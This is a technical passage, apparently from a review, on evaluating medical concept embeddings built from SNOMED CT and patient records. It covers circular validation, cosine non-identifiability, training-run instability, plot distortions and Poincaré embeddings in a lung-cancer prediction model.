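Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (**w**ᵢ · **w̃**ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ᵢ⁰‖²

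Here Xᵢⱼ measures how often codes i and j occur together, and f weights each pair. **w**ᵢ is the vector for code i, **w**ᵢ⁰ is its vector from the first stage, and **w̃**ⱼ belongs to a second set of vectors that GloVe learns at the same time. The second sum penalizes moving a code away from its position in the graph embedding, and λ scales this penalty.

For example, suppose a vector has only one coordinate, which would be 1 based on the graph alone and 2 based on the records alone, and let λ be 1. For a common code whose records have a total weight of 9, the best compromise is (9 × 2 + 1 × 1)/10 = 1.9. For a rare code with a weight of 0.1, it is (0.1 × 2 + 1 × 1)/1.1 = 1.09. The rare code has hardly moved, so nearly everything in its vector comes from its place in the taxonomy. A developer can measure how far each code moved in the second stage to find the codes for which the records provided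 little information.

### The circularity problem

If an embedding agrees with the taxonomy it was trained on, the training worked, but the agreement is not evidence about patients or about the network that will use the vectors. If an editor had mistakenly filed viral pneumonia under wrist fractures, training would place it among the fractures, and a test that used the same links would give the embedding a perfect score. A reader would notice the error only if they already knew that pneumonia is a lung disease.

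In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues compared their Snomed2Vec embeddings of over 300,000 SNOMED CT concepts, made with node2vec and Poincaré methods, with Cui2Vec, which does not learn from a graph. Their similarity test measured how well cosine similarity separated related pairs of concepts from random pairs of the same types. The related pairs came from the same SNOMED CT graph used to train the Snomed2Vec embeddings. In their one test on patient data, they used the embeddings to predict the diagnoses at a person's next visit in MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive care patients.

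| Embedding | "Is a" pairs of disorders | Other related disorders | Disorders and chemicals | Next-visit diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.394 |
| Poincaré | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.420 |
| Cui2Vec | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.395 |

Agarwal and colleagues call their similarity scores statistical power, but some scores are negative, which a probability such as power cannot be. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact values. Node2vec scored about five or six times as high as Cui2Vec on pairs taken from the graph, which is the result the abstract emphasises, but the two methods performed equally well on patients. The Poincaré embedding did best on patients, although it could barely detect any relation outside the hierarchy. No clinician judged the results.

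The same problem affects embeddings trained on records. If a method learns from how often conditions occur together, a high correlation with those counts shows only that it fitted them. Plots can mislead for the same reason. GRAM, for example, builds each diagnosis's vector partly from its ancestors in the taxonomy. In its published plots, codes from the same category cluster together, which may look like evidence that the model learned medical relationships, but the categories were part of its input.

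### Tests against other evidence

*KEEP* compared its two-stage embedding with embeddings from each stage alone, using the records of about 500,000 people in UK Biobank. Two of the tests again checked the fitting. One correlated cosine similarity with how often conditions occurred together, and the other correlated it with Resnik similarity, which is based on the most specific ancestor that two concepts share. Resnik similarity is −log p, where p is the proportion of all concepts that lie below that ancestor, so sharing a narrow category counts for more than sharing a broad one.

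A third test drew more directly on clinical knowledge. For each of eight conditions, the researchers listed other conditions known to occur with it. They counted a listed condition as found if it was more similar to the main one than 95% of randomly chosen conditions were. The table gives the two correlations and, for three of the eight conditions, the share of listed conditions found.

| Embedding | Resnik similarity | Co-occurrence | Type 1 diabetes | Obesity | Prematurity |
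|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec (graph) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| GloVe (records) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| *KEEP* (both) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The graph embedding was the most faithful to the taxonomy but found only 9% of the conditions that go with obesity. This shows fairly directly that closeness in a taxonomy differs from clinical association. The combined embedding had the best average rank of the eleven methods, 2.13. (The paper's text gives 1.19, which is impossible because other methods beat the combined embedding on four of the eight conditions.) The lists are not completely independent of the training material, since the researchers took some relationships from medical ontologies. No panel of clinicians rated the neighbours.

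The combined embedding also tended to improve prediction, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores about the same as the proportion of patients who have the outcome. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 1.7% developed peripheral vascular disease, and the combined vectors scored 0.28 at predicting it, against 0.20 for the graph alone and 0.13 for the records alone. For readmission within 30 days among emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database, the combined vectors scored 0.122, the graph alone 0.103 and the records alone 0.113. For heart attacks in people with angina, all three scored 0.22, although their neighbourhoods were very different.

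ClinVec has had the most direct test by clinicians. Johnson and colleagues built it without patient records. They joined the 153,166 codes with 2,873,025 links, taken from medical vocabularies, conversion tables and associations that software had extracted from the research literature. They then trained a graph transformer, a network that updates each code's vector using its neighbours' vectors, to predict links they had hidden.

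For each of 96 diseases, the researchers picked the 20 SNOMED CT codes closest to it and 20 at random, excluding any code directly linked to the disease in the graph. Clinicians in Israel and the United States rated each code's relevance from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly relevant). The mean cosine similarities for ratings 1 to 5 were 0.30, 0.53, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.61. The embedding separated unrelated codes from the rest quite well, but it was much worse at distinguishing slightly relevant codes (rated 2) from highly relevant ones (rated 5), whose means differed by only 0.08. Excluding direct links makes the test fairer, although two codes may still be close because both link to a third.

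Agreement was weakest for cancers. Many of the codes with high similarity but a low rating concerned a neighbouring part of the body. For example, thyroid conditions were among the closest codes to salivary gland cancer. The glands are near each other in the neck and some autoimmune diseases affect them, but thyroid conditions have no direct bearing on salivary gland cancer.

Johnson and colleagues also trained the same type of network on two other graphs and compared the resulting clusters on two measures. The silhouette score measures how tight and separate clusters are, and adjusted mutual information measures how well they match known categories (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). ClinVec's disease clusters had a silhouette score of 0.54 and adjusted mutual information of 0.31. Those from PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph, had the same silhouette score, but their adjusted mutual information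 was 0.02. This is a good reason to be careful with plots, because clusters can look tidy and still barely match the disease categories.

In one use of ClinVec, the distances explain a prediction. To estimate someone's risk of chronic kidney disease, the researchers selected the codes nearest to the disease in the embedding, then added up the similarity scores of those that appeared in the person's record. If a record contained two such codes, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score would be 1.4, and a doctor could see which codes produced it. In a matched sample of Israeli patients, 6.2% of those around the 10th percentile of the score had the disease, compared with 23.4% of those above the 99th. A downstream network that receives the vectors isn't limited to this sum and can combine their coordinates in any way it learns during training.

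### Two pairs of lung conditions

Doctors may call two conditions related because a classification groups them, the same patients tend to have both, they share a cause, or they have a similar outlook. For example, a severe stroke and an advanced cancer can carry a similar risk of death within a year but have little else in common. An embedding trained on "is a" links contains direct information only about the classification.

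Tobacco dependence and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are far apart in SNOMED CT. In the online code browser Find-A-Code, the entry *Tobacco dependence syndrome 89765005* shows one path of four links up to "disease", through nicotine dependence, psychoactive substance dependence and disorder caused by psychoactive substance. The entry *Severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 313299006* shows a path of three links from COPD to "disease", through chronic disease of respiratory system and chronic disease. The two conditions are therefore seven links apart on these paths, which meet only at "disease", a category that covers almost all illness. If 90% of the concepts in a graph were below "disease", the two conditions' Resnik similarity would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.1.

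Tobacco dependence and COPD are closely connected clinically. Smoking is a major cause of COPD, and both conditions matter to a model that predicts lung cancer, because smokers and people with COPD are more likely to develop it. SNOMED CT's other relations would not bring the pair much closer. Tobacco dependence has nicotine as its causative agent, but the relations in the COPD entry cover only the affected part of the body, the narrowing of the airways and the chronic course of the disease, not smoking.

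Benign and malignant lung tumours are the reverse case. Find-A-Code's *Benign neoplasm of lung 92196005* and *Malignant tumor of lung 363358000* each have a path on which the next concept up is neoplasm of lung, so the two concepts are siblings, only two links apart, like bacterial and viral pneumonia. They share a finding site and differ only in morphology, the type of abnormal tissue. If one concept in a thousand lay below neoplasm of lung, their Resnik similarity would be −ln 0.001, or about 6.9.

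A benign tumour does not spread to other organs and surgery often cures it, while lung cancer is one of the most common causes of death from cancer. An embedding that places these two close together, and tobacco dependence far from COPD, reproduces SNOMED CT correctly, but a doctor who used its distances to judge risk would get both pairs wrong.

### When the taxonomy and the records disagree

Distances based on a taxonomy can also conflict with patient data. Cheong, Yin and colleagues give the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes in *Adaptive Integration of Categorical and Multi-relational Ontologies with EHR Data*. The CCS hierarchy puts both under "diabetes mellitus without complication", so a taxonomy-based embedding places them close together. But they rarely or never occur together in patient records, because a patient normally has one or the other.

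Even this conflict depends on how similarity is defined. Both types of diabetes can damage the eyes and kidneys, so their codes appear with similar other codes, although the two seldom appear in the same record. A method that counts only direct co-occurrence would place them far apart, while one that compares the codes they appear with could place them close together.

Cheong and colleagues' model, ADORE, can loosen the taxonomy where the records conflict with it. It represents each diagnosis as a weighted average of its own vector and those of the categories above it. In GRAM, each category has one vector, which draws all the diagnoses below it together. In ADORE, a category can have up to three vectors, and gains another when a diagnosis puts more than 0.8 of its weight on the newest one. Diagnoses in the same category can then rely on different vectors and move apart. The broadest categories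 ended with 2.75 vectors on average, and those at the fourth level with 1.44. The records seem to have conflicted most often with the broadest categories.

The researchers measured agreement with the taxonomy by calculating each diagnosis's average similarity to the other members of its categories. GRAM scored 0.95 and ADORE 0.67, though ADORE scored 0.93 on the categories it had left whole. On MIMIC-III, ADORE was slightly better at predicting death in hospital (AUROC 0.953 against GRAM's 0.942) and readmission (0.718 against 0.700). Some of the gain could come from SNOMED CT's other relations, which ADORE also uses. A version of ADORE without them scored 0.85 for agreement with the taxonomy, still below GRAM. It kept the improvement for deaths but lost the one for readmission. GRAM's closer agreement with the taxonomy gave it no advantage in predicting either outcome.

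The paper also shows how easy it is to read too much into a cluster. ADORE split the category "other bacterial pneumonia" into three groups, and Cheong and colleagues call the split clinically meaningful because one group, with the ICD-9 codes 482.30, 482.41 and 482.42, is related to streptococcus. But only 482.30 refers to streptococcal pneumonia; the other two codes refer to pneumonia caused by *Staphylococcus aureus*, a different bacterium. There may be another good reason to group the three codes, but the stated one is wrong, and it would convince most readers who did not look up the codes.

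### The cost of mixing in other information

One response is to combine the taxonomy with other sources. Adding patient records to *KEEP* raised the share of obesity's associated conditions it found from 9% to 93%, while its correlation with the taxonomy fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. ClinVec instead adds associations from the research literature. *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (Su, Messica and colleagues, 2025) goes further by representing each code with its text description, its place in a hierarchy and its relations to other codes, including diseases that occur together and the drugs that treat them. Distances in embeddings like these should better match what doctors mean by "related".

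Embeddings that combine a taxonomy with patient records are also harder to interpret. In the taxonomy-only embedding, a short distance had one main explanation. Suppose that the two lung tumours have a similarity of 0.9 in the taxonomy and 0.3 in patient records, while tobacco dependence and COPD have a similarity of 0.3 in the taxonomy and 0.9 in the records. An embedding that weighted both sources equally would give each pair a similarity of 0.6, and the reader could not tell from the distance which source made each pair similar. These numbers are invented and real training does not take a simple average, but the same difficulty arises.

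The neighbours of type 1 diabetes in ClinVec include an insulin test, heart and circulatory complications, and codes for eye examinations. All are relevant, but the test is used to investigate the disease, the complications are consequences of it, and the eye examinations are routine checks. ClinVec's graph does not record the type or direction of each link, so a cause and its effect appear only as neighbours. Different diseases can also be close together because they involve similar organs and symptoms. When Johnson and colleagues added up the vectors for the symptoms of COPD, the total had a similarity of 0.86 to lung cancer, compared with an average of 0.77 between a disease and its own symptoms across the nine diseases they tested.

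Records also reflect local habits, and Ayala Solares and colleagues report that some of the patterns their experts saw seemed to come from how the health system records diseases. Combining a graph with records does not always produce a better embedding than using either one alone. For prematurity, the graph embedding in *KEEP* found 62% of the associated conditions and the records embedding found 76%, but the combination found 57%.

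Keeping the sources separate can limit the confusion. ADORE stores information from co-occurrence and from the ontologies in separate halves of each vector, so a developer can measure the distance between two codes in each half. For an individual pair, it is even simpler to look up the path between the two concepts in the taxonomy and the number of patients in the original data who have both.

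## When do distances mislead about the embedding itself?

A list of nearest neighbours is informative only if training fixes the distances behind it, and several common training methods do not fix them. Two embeddings can give identical predictions for every patient but differ in which diagnoses are close together, and running the same program twice on the same data can produce different neighbours.

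### Same predictions, different similarities

Suppose a model represents two concepts with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). It scores each concept by doubling the first coordinate, tripling the second, and adding the results. The scores are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 − 3 = −1. The vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the concepts appear unrelated.

Dividing the second coordinate of both vectors by ten and multiplying its weight by ten gives the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with weights 2 and 30. The scores are still 5 and −1, but the cosine is now 0.99/1.01 = 0.98, so the concepts look almost identical. Multiplying the original coordinate by ten instead, and dividing its weight by ten, gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), with weights 2 and 0.3. The scores are again the same, but the cosine is −0.98. No amount of data on the scores could show which version is right. Statisticians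 call such a model non-identifiable, because different parameter values fit equally well.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this problem in matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. The method approximates X, a table of which users chose which items, by the product XABᵀ, where A and B are learned matrices and each row of B is one item's embedding. In a clinical version, the users would be patients and the items diagnosis codes. Multiplying a column of A by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number leaves the product unchanged but can change the cosines between items. When the embedding has as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters,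 three reasonable scalings of the same solution gave very different cosine similarities between items.

Clinical researchers also use factorisation. *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research* (2025) describes embeddings of codes from five health systems, made by factorising a table of how strongly codes occur together. The method, singular value decomposition, gives each dimension a scale. The designer chooses how much of that scale to include in the code vectors, and the cosine similarities between the vectors depend on that choice.

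### Which training objectives allow this

Steck and colleagues compared two objectives that differ only in how they penalise large values. The first penalty, λ‖ABᵀ‖², depends only on the product of the factors A and B, so shrinking one and enlarging the other to compensate does not change it. The second, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), penalises each factor separately, so only one scaling minimises it. The solution can still rotate, but rotation does not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this unique scaling gives the most meaningful similarities.

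Skip-gram, the learning step in word2vec and node2vec, can also have this problem. It learns two vectors for each concept, one for its role as a target and one for its role in another concept's context. The loss contains only dot products between a target vector and a context vector. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) points out that multiplying every target vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all these products unchanged.

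GloVe also uses two sets of vectors, so the first part of the objective in *KEEP* has the same freedom. The second part removes that freedom, but only by tying the embedding to whatever coordinates node2vec happened to produce.

DistMult, a method for typed relations, scores a triple by multiplying the matching coordinates of the head, relation and tail, then summing the products. Doubling one coordinate in every concept and dividing it by four in every relation therefore changes the distances between concepts but not the scores. A separate penalty on the vectors would prevent this rescaling. TransE scores a triple by a distance, so stretching a dimension does change its scores.

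*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that cosine similarity misleads when training has not constrained the angles between vectors. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2(1 − cosine), so both measures rank neighbours identically, and free rescaling would violate the length constraint. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because dividing a vector such as (1, 0.1) by its length does not change its direction.

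The result Bouhsine claims to prove is slightly too strong. The vectors (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, while (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) have a cosine of 0. All four vectors have length 1, and suitable weights give both pairs the same scores. Requiring unit length determines the scaling only when there are many concepts whose vectors point in varied directions, as would normally be true of a large clinical vocabulary.

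### Any invertible change of coordinates

Rescaling is a special case of multiplying by an invertible matrix D, the more general change described in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026). D can be any invertible matrix, including one that mixes dimensions. If a network multiplies a vector h by weights W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives the same output.

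Cain tested this by inserting matrices into two small image networks. In one, trained on handwritten digits, cosines between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard index of 0.72. About 16% of neighbours changed, since two lists of ten with 8.4 neighbours in common score about 0.72. Cain reports 28%, but the Jaccard index divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on at least one list. In the other network, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of images a different nearest neighbour. These results show how far distances can move without affecting predictions when matrices are inserted deliberately, and ordinary training may move them less.

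One remedy is whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they have the same spread in every direction. Whitening turns the pair (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and does the same to the pair (1, 10) and (1, −10), so all three versions of the example agree. But whitening is a convention for choosing coordinates, and this agreement is not evidence that the resulting similarities are medically right. It also enlarges dimensions that contain little but noise.

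### Uneven clouds and dominant dimensions

Even when training fixes the coordinates, cosine can be a poor measure if the vectors vary mostly in one direction. For example, (10, 1, −1) and (10, −1, 1) have opposite second and third coordinates, but the large first coordinate brings their cosine to 98/102 ≈ 0.96.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when this matters, using 19 text encoders, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs. For each encoder, Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. For the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the reference labels by only 0.001 on average. For the other nine, the average gain was 0.055. The best alternatives compared the order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences,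 which limits the influence of one huge value. In the worst case, GPT-2, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

Removing the ten strongest directions from the nine uneven encoders raised cosine's average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. The same check is easy to run on clinical vectors, but the 1% threshold does not apply to vectors with few dimensions, because with ten dimensions the largest share of variance is at least 10% even when the variance is spread equally.

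A few coordinates are less likely to dominate cosine similarity in most clinical concept embeddings, because these give each code one fixed vector. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) removed the coordinate that contributed most to cosine. The remaining coordinates still explained about 99% of the variation in the original similarities for Word2vec and GloVe, which use fixed vectors, but under 5% in the second-to-last layer of BERT, a transformer. Setting each coordinate to zero showed that the dominant ones were not those with the most effect on the model's output. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought cosine closer to human judgments of word similarity. Anyone who inspects vectors from inside a clinical transformer should therefore standardise them before interpreting their neighbours.

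### Common codes and hubs

A code's frequency can affect its similarity to other codes, regardless of its meaning. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained word embeddings on Wikipedia with three methods and compared random pairs of words. In all three, pairs of very common words had the highest average cosine similarity. Ayala Solares and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical embedding, where the most common diagnoses had nearly the same vector. Common conditions may be related, however, so a fair test compares a pair's similarity with that of random pairs of equally common codes.

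A related distortion affects neighbour lists. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring this distortion, defines hubs as points that appear unusually often among the nearest neighbours of others, and antihubs as points that never appear. Both become more common as dimensions increase. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) explains that points near the average of the data are more likely to become hubs. In the least affected of the image embeddings in *GICDM* (2026), the top 1% of points appeared in lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% appeared in none.

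No one seems to have published comparable counts for clinical codes. A hub diagnosis would look closely related to many illnesses because of its position in the embedding. An antihub disease would be missing from every other code's list of nearest neighbours, so a developer who browsed the lists might conclude that it was unrelated to any other disease. The developer could find both hubs and antihubs with a few lines of programming that count how many lists each code appears in.

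### Changes between training runs

Training normally starts from random values and draws random examples, both determined by a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds almost always produce different coordinates, which is harmless if the distances stay the same. Comparing the two runs' neighbour lists shows whether they do.

Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on 348,566 medical abstracts and examined 25,491 concepts. On average, about six of a concept's ten nearest neighbours were the same in all three runs. A rare concept could be as stable as a common one. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" 32 times, yet each kept eight of its ten neighbours. Across all concepts, the correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2. Stability correlated more strongly,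 at about −0.5 to −0.6, with how evenly a concept's occurrences were spread over different context words. A concept that always appears with similar words receives consistent training, even if it is rare.

Hospital notes gave worse results. In *Writing habits and telltale neighbors* (2019), Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier trained ten embeddings on each type of note in MIMIC-III. They kept a concept only if at least half of its five nearest neighbours matched, on average, between runs. This left 1,599 of 6,381 concepts in discharge summaries, but only 2 of 4,912 in one set of 223,586 nursing notes. The amount of text explained almost none of the difference between note types.

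Knowledge graph methods have the same weakness, at least on general graphs. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven methods with five seeds each. On a graph of general facts, DistMult's accuracy at filling in missing concepts barely changed between runs, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.002, but two runs shared on average only 5.6 of a concept's ten nearest neighbours. Changing the starting values, the order of the training examples or the choice of negative examples was enough on its own to cause this, as was using a different graphics processor with the same seed. A developer who checks only whether accuracy is stable would miss this problem. Features extracted from a clinical network can also vary, although in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) 77% of matched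 features shared at least two of their three main variables across seeds.

### What t-SNE and UMAP plots distort

Most published pictures of embeddings come from t-SNE or UMAP, which map the vectors to two dimensions. Some distortion is unavoidable. For example, four distinct points in a plane can't all be the same distance apart, as four one-hot vectors are.

t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. For a point i, the probability that it would pick j as a neighbour is proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is their distance and σᵢ is a width that the program sets separately for each point. A second formula gives probabilities for distances on the page. The program averages the two directions for each pair and moves the points to reduce

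C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the original probability for a pair and qᵢⱼ is the one on the page. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which the page shows as too far apart, adds 0.23 to C. For a pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, which the page shows as too close, the term is −0.02. The program pays for that mistake only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and other pairs then receive less. It therefore works hardest at keeping close neighbours together.

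Gaps between clusters contain much less information. The exponential is about 0.011 at a distance of three widths, 0.000004 at five and practically zero at ten. Gaps of five and ten widths therefore give almost the same value, so the plot may show them as equal or even reverse their order.

Cluster sizes are unreliable because the program chooses each point's width, σᵢ, to give every point roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Points in sparse regions therefore get larger widths. If every distance within an isolated cluster doubled, the widths would double too and the probabilities would not change. A tight group of nearly identical codes can therefore fill as much of the page as a loose group of very different ones.

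UMAP has similar limits. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, adjusts the strength of the links to local distances, then pulls linked points together and pushes random other pairs apart. Runs without a fixed seed give different layouts. *ibUMAP* (2026) warns that clusters computed from a layout can change between runs even when the layouts look similar overall, and that agreement between runs does not show that either layout is faithful to the original vectors.

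Vectors that are close in the embedding can end up far apart in a plot. *Distributed representation of patients and its use for medical cost prediction* (2019) plotted diagnosis codes and found that some codes for superficial injuries were far from each other, though their original vectors had very high cosine similarity. *Natural language word embeddings as a glimpse into healthcare language*, which plotted 300-dimensional vectors for phrases in hospital records, therefore overstates when it says that t-SNE "ensures" that close vectors remain close. Patterns in a plot are worth checking against the original distances.

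### Which problems affect Poincaré embeddings

Poincaré embeddings cannot be freely rescaled, because their loss depends directly on the hyperbolic distances between concepts, and stretching one dimension changes those distances. But isometries of the ball can move the whole embedding without changing any distance. *Unsupervised Hierarchy Matching with Optimal Transport over Hyperbolic Spaces* (2019) describes them as a hyperbolic shift followed by a rotation. In one dimension, the shift by v takes x to (v + x)/(1 + vx).

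Suppose pneumonia is at 0, viral pneumonia at 0.5 and bacterial pneumonia at −0.5. Shifting by −0.5 moves them to −0.5, 0 and −0.8. Viral and bacterial pneumonia are still 2.20 apart, and each is still 1.10 from pneumonia, so the loss is the same. But viral pneumonia is now at the centre, and a reader who measured depth by distance from the centre would conclude that it is the most general of the three.

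This matters because Nickel and Kiela present distance from the centre as the part of the embedding that captures hierarchy. Takehara and Kobayashi (2021), in *Representing Hierarchical Structure by Using Cone Embedding*, object that a quantity is not a proper indicator of hierarchy if it can change while the loss stays the same. The objection is mathematically correct, but it does not mean that the indicator always fails. General concepts still tend to lie in the middle of the cloud of points, though the loss does not guarantee that this middle stays at the centre of the ball. A developer can check this by correlating each concept's distance from the centre with its depth in the taxonomy, or can add an ordering term to the training objective, like the one Dilworth and colleagues used.

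Cosine similarity is unsuitable for these embeddings. Shifting the original positions by 0.8 instead puts viral pneumonia at 0.93 and bacterial pneumonia at 0.5, on the same side of the centre. Their hyperbolic distance is still 2.20, but their cosine changes from −1 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues used cosine in their similarity tests on SNOMED CT, so the measure may explain some of the Poincaré embedding's poor results there.

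Two-dimensional pictures of the ball also mislead because they shrink distances near the edge. Two points in the same direction, 0.9 and 0.99 from the centre, are 0.09 apart on the page but 2.35 apart in hyperbolic distance. Measured from the centre, the same hyperbolic distance spans 0.83 on the page.

The evidence on hubs is mixed. *On Hyperbolic Embeddings in 2D Object Detection* (2022) found fewer signs of hubs in hyperbolic space than in Euclidean space. Hubs may still form in a hyperbolic embedding of a taxonomy, because a broad concept at the centre can be closer to many specific concepts than they are to each other.

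### Checks before trusting a distance

The first check is to train the embedding with several seeds and report how many of each concept's neighbours stay the same, along with the average across concepts. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier averaged each pair's cosine distance over all ten runs before listing neighbours. Averaging coordinates would not work, because each run can have a different orientation. In a Poincaré ball, a shift between runs can also change distances from the centre. *On Procrustes Analysis in Hyperbolic Space* (2021) gives a method for aligning two hyperbolic embeddings by centring each one and then estimating the rotation between them.

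The distance measure should match the one used in training, such as hyperbolic distance for a Poincaré embedding or cosine for vectors that training kept at length 1. No distance between target vectors exactly matches skip-gram training, because the loss compares target vectors only with context vectors. For such embeddings, it is worth checking the nearest neighbours again after standardising or whitening the vectors, and relying only on those that appear each time.

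Rank agreement tests whether the order of the distances matches the order in the graph. It uses Spearman's correlation, which ignores the size of the distances and compares only their ranks. The graph distance can be the number of links or a measure that accounts for depth. *A Neuro-ontology for the neurological examination* applied one such measure to SNOMED CT:

distance(a, b) = 1 − 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

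where c is the most specific ancestor that a and b share. Two siblings at depth 7 with a parent at depth 6 have a distance of 1 − 12/14 = 0.14. If "disease" is at depth 2, tobacco dependence at depth 6 and COPD at depth 5, the last two have a distance of 1 − 4/11 = 0.64.

The correlation depends on which pairs of codes are compared. *KEEP* compared each code with its ten most similar codes and 150 random ones, then took the median correlation over 250 repetitions. Such a correlation can be high simply because near codes differ from random ones, even if the order among the near codes is wrong. Calculating it separately for the near codes would show whether the order at the top of a neighbour list is reliable.

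Finally, a developer should compare surprising neighbours with the original graph. An embedding trained only on a taxonomy has no medical information beyond the taxonomy's links. If two concepts are close in every run but have no short path between them in the graph, their closeness is therefore probably a fault in the embedding rather than a new medical relationship.

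## Why do distances between inputs not reveal how the network predicts?

Even a stable, accurately measured distance describes only the vectors that enter the downstream network. The network combines those vectors using weights it learned for a particular outcome, and two networks can combine the same vectors quite differently. The lung cancer study by John and colleagues is a useful example because it describes each step between the taxonomy and the predicted risk.

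### The lung cancer study

The records came from Optum EHR, a database of 111.4 million patients of US healthcare providers. The task was to predict whether people aged 45 to 65 would develop lung cancer within three years of a visit in 2016. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the same database and task definition, and included 5,987,928 people, of whom 5,937 (0.1%) developed lung cancer. In that study, accuracy on this task kept rising as training data was added, up to the full training set, so extra medical knowledge might help.

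The 2025 models had 26,906 possible inputs, including diagnoses, drug prescriptions, age, sex and a score for chronic illness. The researchers embedded 38,351 SNOMED CT concepts, which included every finding in the records and all its ancestors that were also findings. They trained Poincaré embeddings with 3, 10, 30 and 100 dimensions and used each in a ResNet and a transformer. The baseline models started from random Euclidean vectors, with 256 dimensions in the ResNet and 192 in the transformer, and learned their values during training.

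With the Poincaré embeddings, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to as much as 0.72 for the ResNet and from 0.67 to as much as 0.70 for the transformer. Calibration, measured as the average difference between predicted and observed risk, changed little, and John and colleagues think the small changes may be noise. They did not test a shuffled taxonomy, so the gain in AUROC may not come from the taxonomy's medical content.

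John and colleagues write that using the embedding "doesn't automatically make the overall deep learning model interpretable". Distances show how concepts relate in the hierarchy, but the mechanisms that produce the predictions "remain largely opaque". The study measured discrimination and calibration but not interpretability.

### The logarithmic map

The model first looks up a diagnosis code's Poincaré vector. The researchers froze these vectors, so training on lung cancer could not change them, and at this point the distances are exactly the ones a developer would inspect. But ordinary network layers multiply and add coordinates as if space were flat. The model therefore applies a logarithmic map, which moves each point from the curved ball to a flat space. The usual choice is the map at the centre of the ball, for which Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*,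 give the formula

log₀(x) = artanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

where artanh(z) = ½ ln((1 + z)/(1 − z)). The point keeps its direction and its length becomes artanh(‖x‖). Its hyperbolic distance from the centre is 2 artanh(‖x‖), so doubling the mapped vectors puts both spaces on the same scale.

On that scale, the map preserves each concept's distance from the centre but generally not the distances between concepts. For example, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) in the ball are each 2.944 from the centre and 5.20 from each other. The map sends them to (2.944, 0) and (0, 2.944), which are √(2.944² + 2.944²) = 4.16 apart. The direct route between them was 0.88 times as long as the route through the centre, and is now 0.71 times as long, as it would be in ordinary Euclidean space. The map therefore removes the ball's advantage for representing trees.

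The map can also change which concept is nearest. Suppose viral pneumonia lies at a coordinate distance of 0.99 from the centre, and its parent, pneumonia, lies in the same direction at 0.8. An unrelated diagnosis also lies at 0.99, in a direction 10 degrees away. In the ball, viral pneumonia is 3.10 from pneumonia and 5.71 from the unrelated diagnosis. After mapping, it is still 3.10 from pneumonia but only 0.92 from the unrelated diagnosis, which is now the nearer of the two.

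Yüzbaşı and Küçükarslan Yüzbaşı (2026), in *Lorentz Hyperbolic Weighted Regression*, prove how large the error can be. If two points both lie within a hyperbolic distance ρ of the centre, then

flat distance ≤ hyperbolic distance ≤ (sinh ρ / ρ) × flat distance

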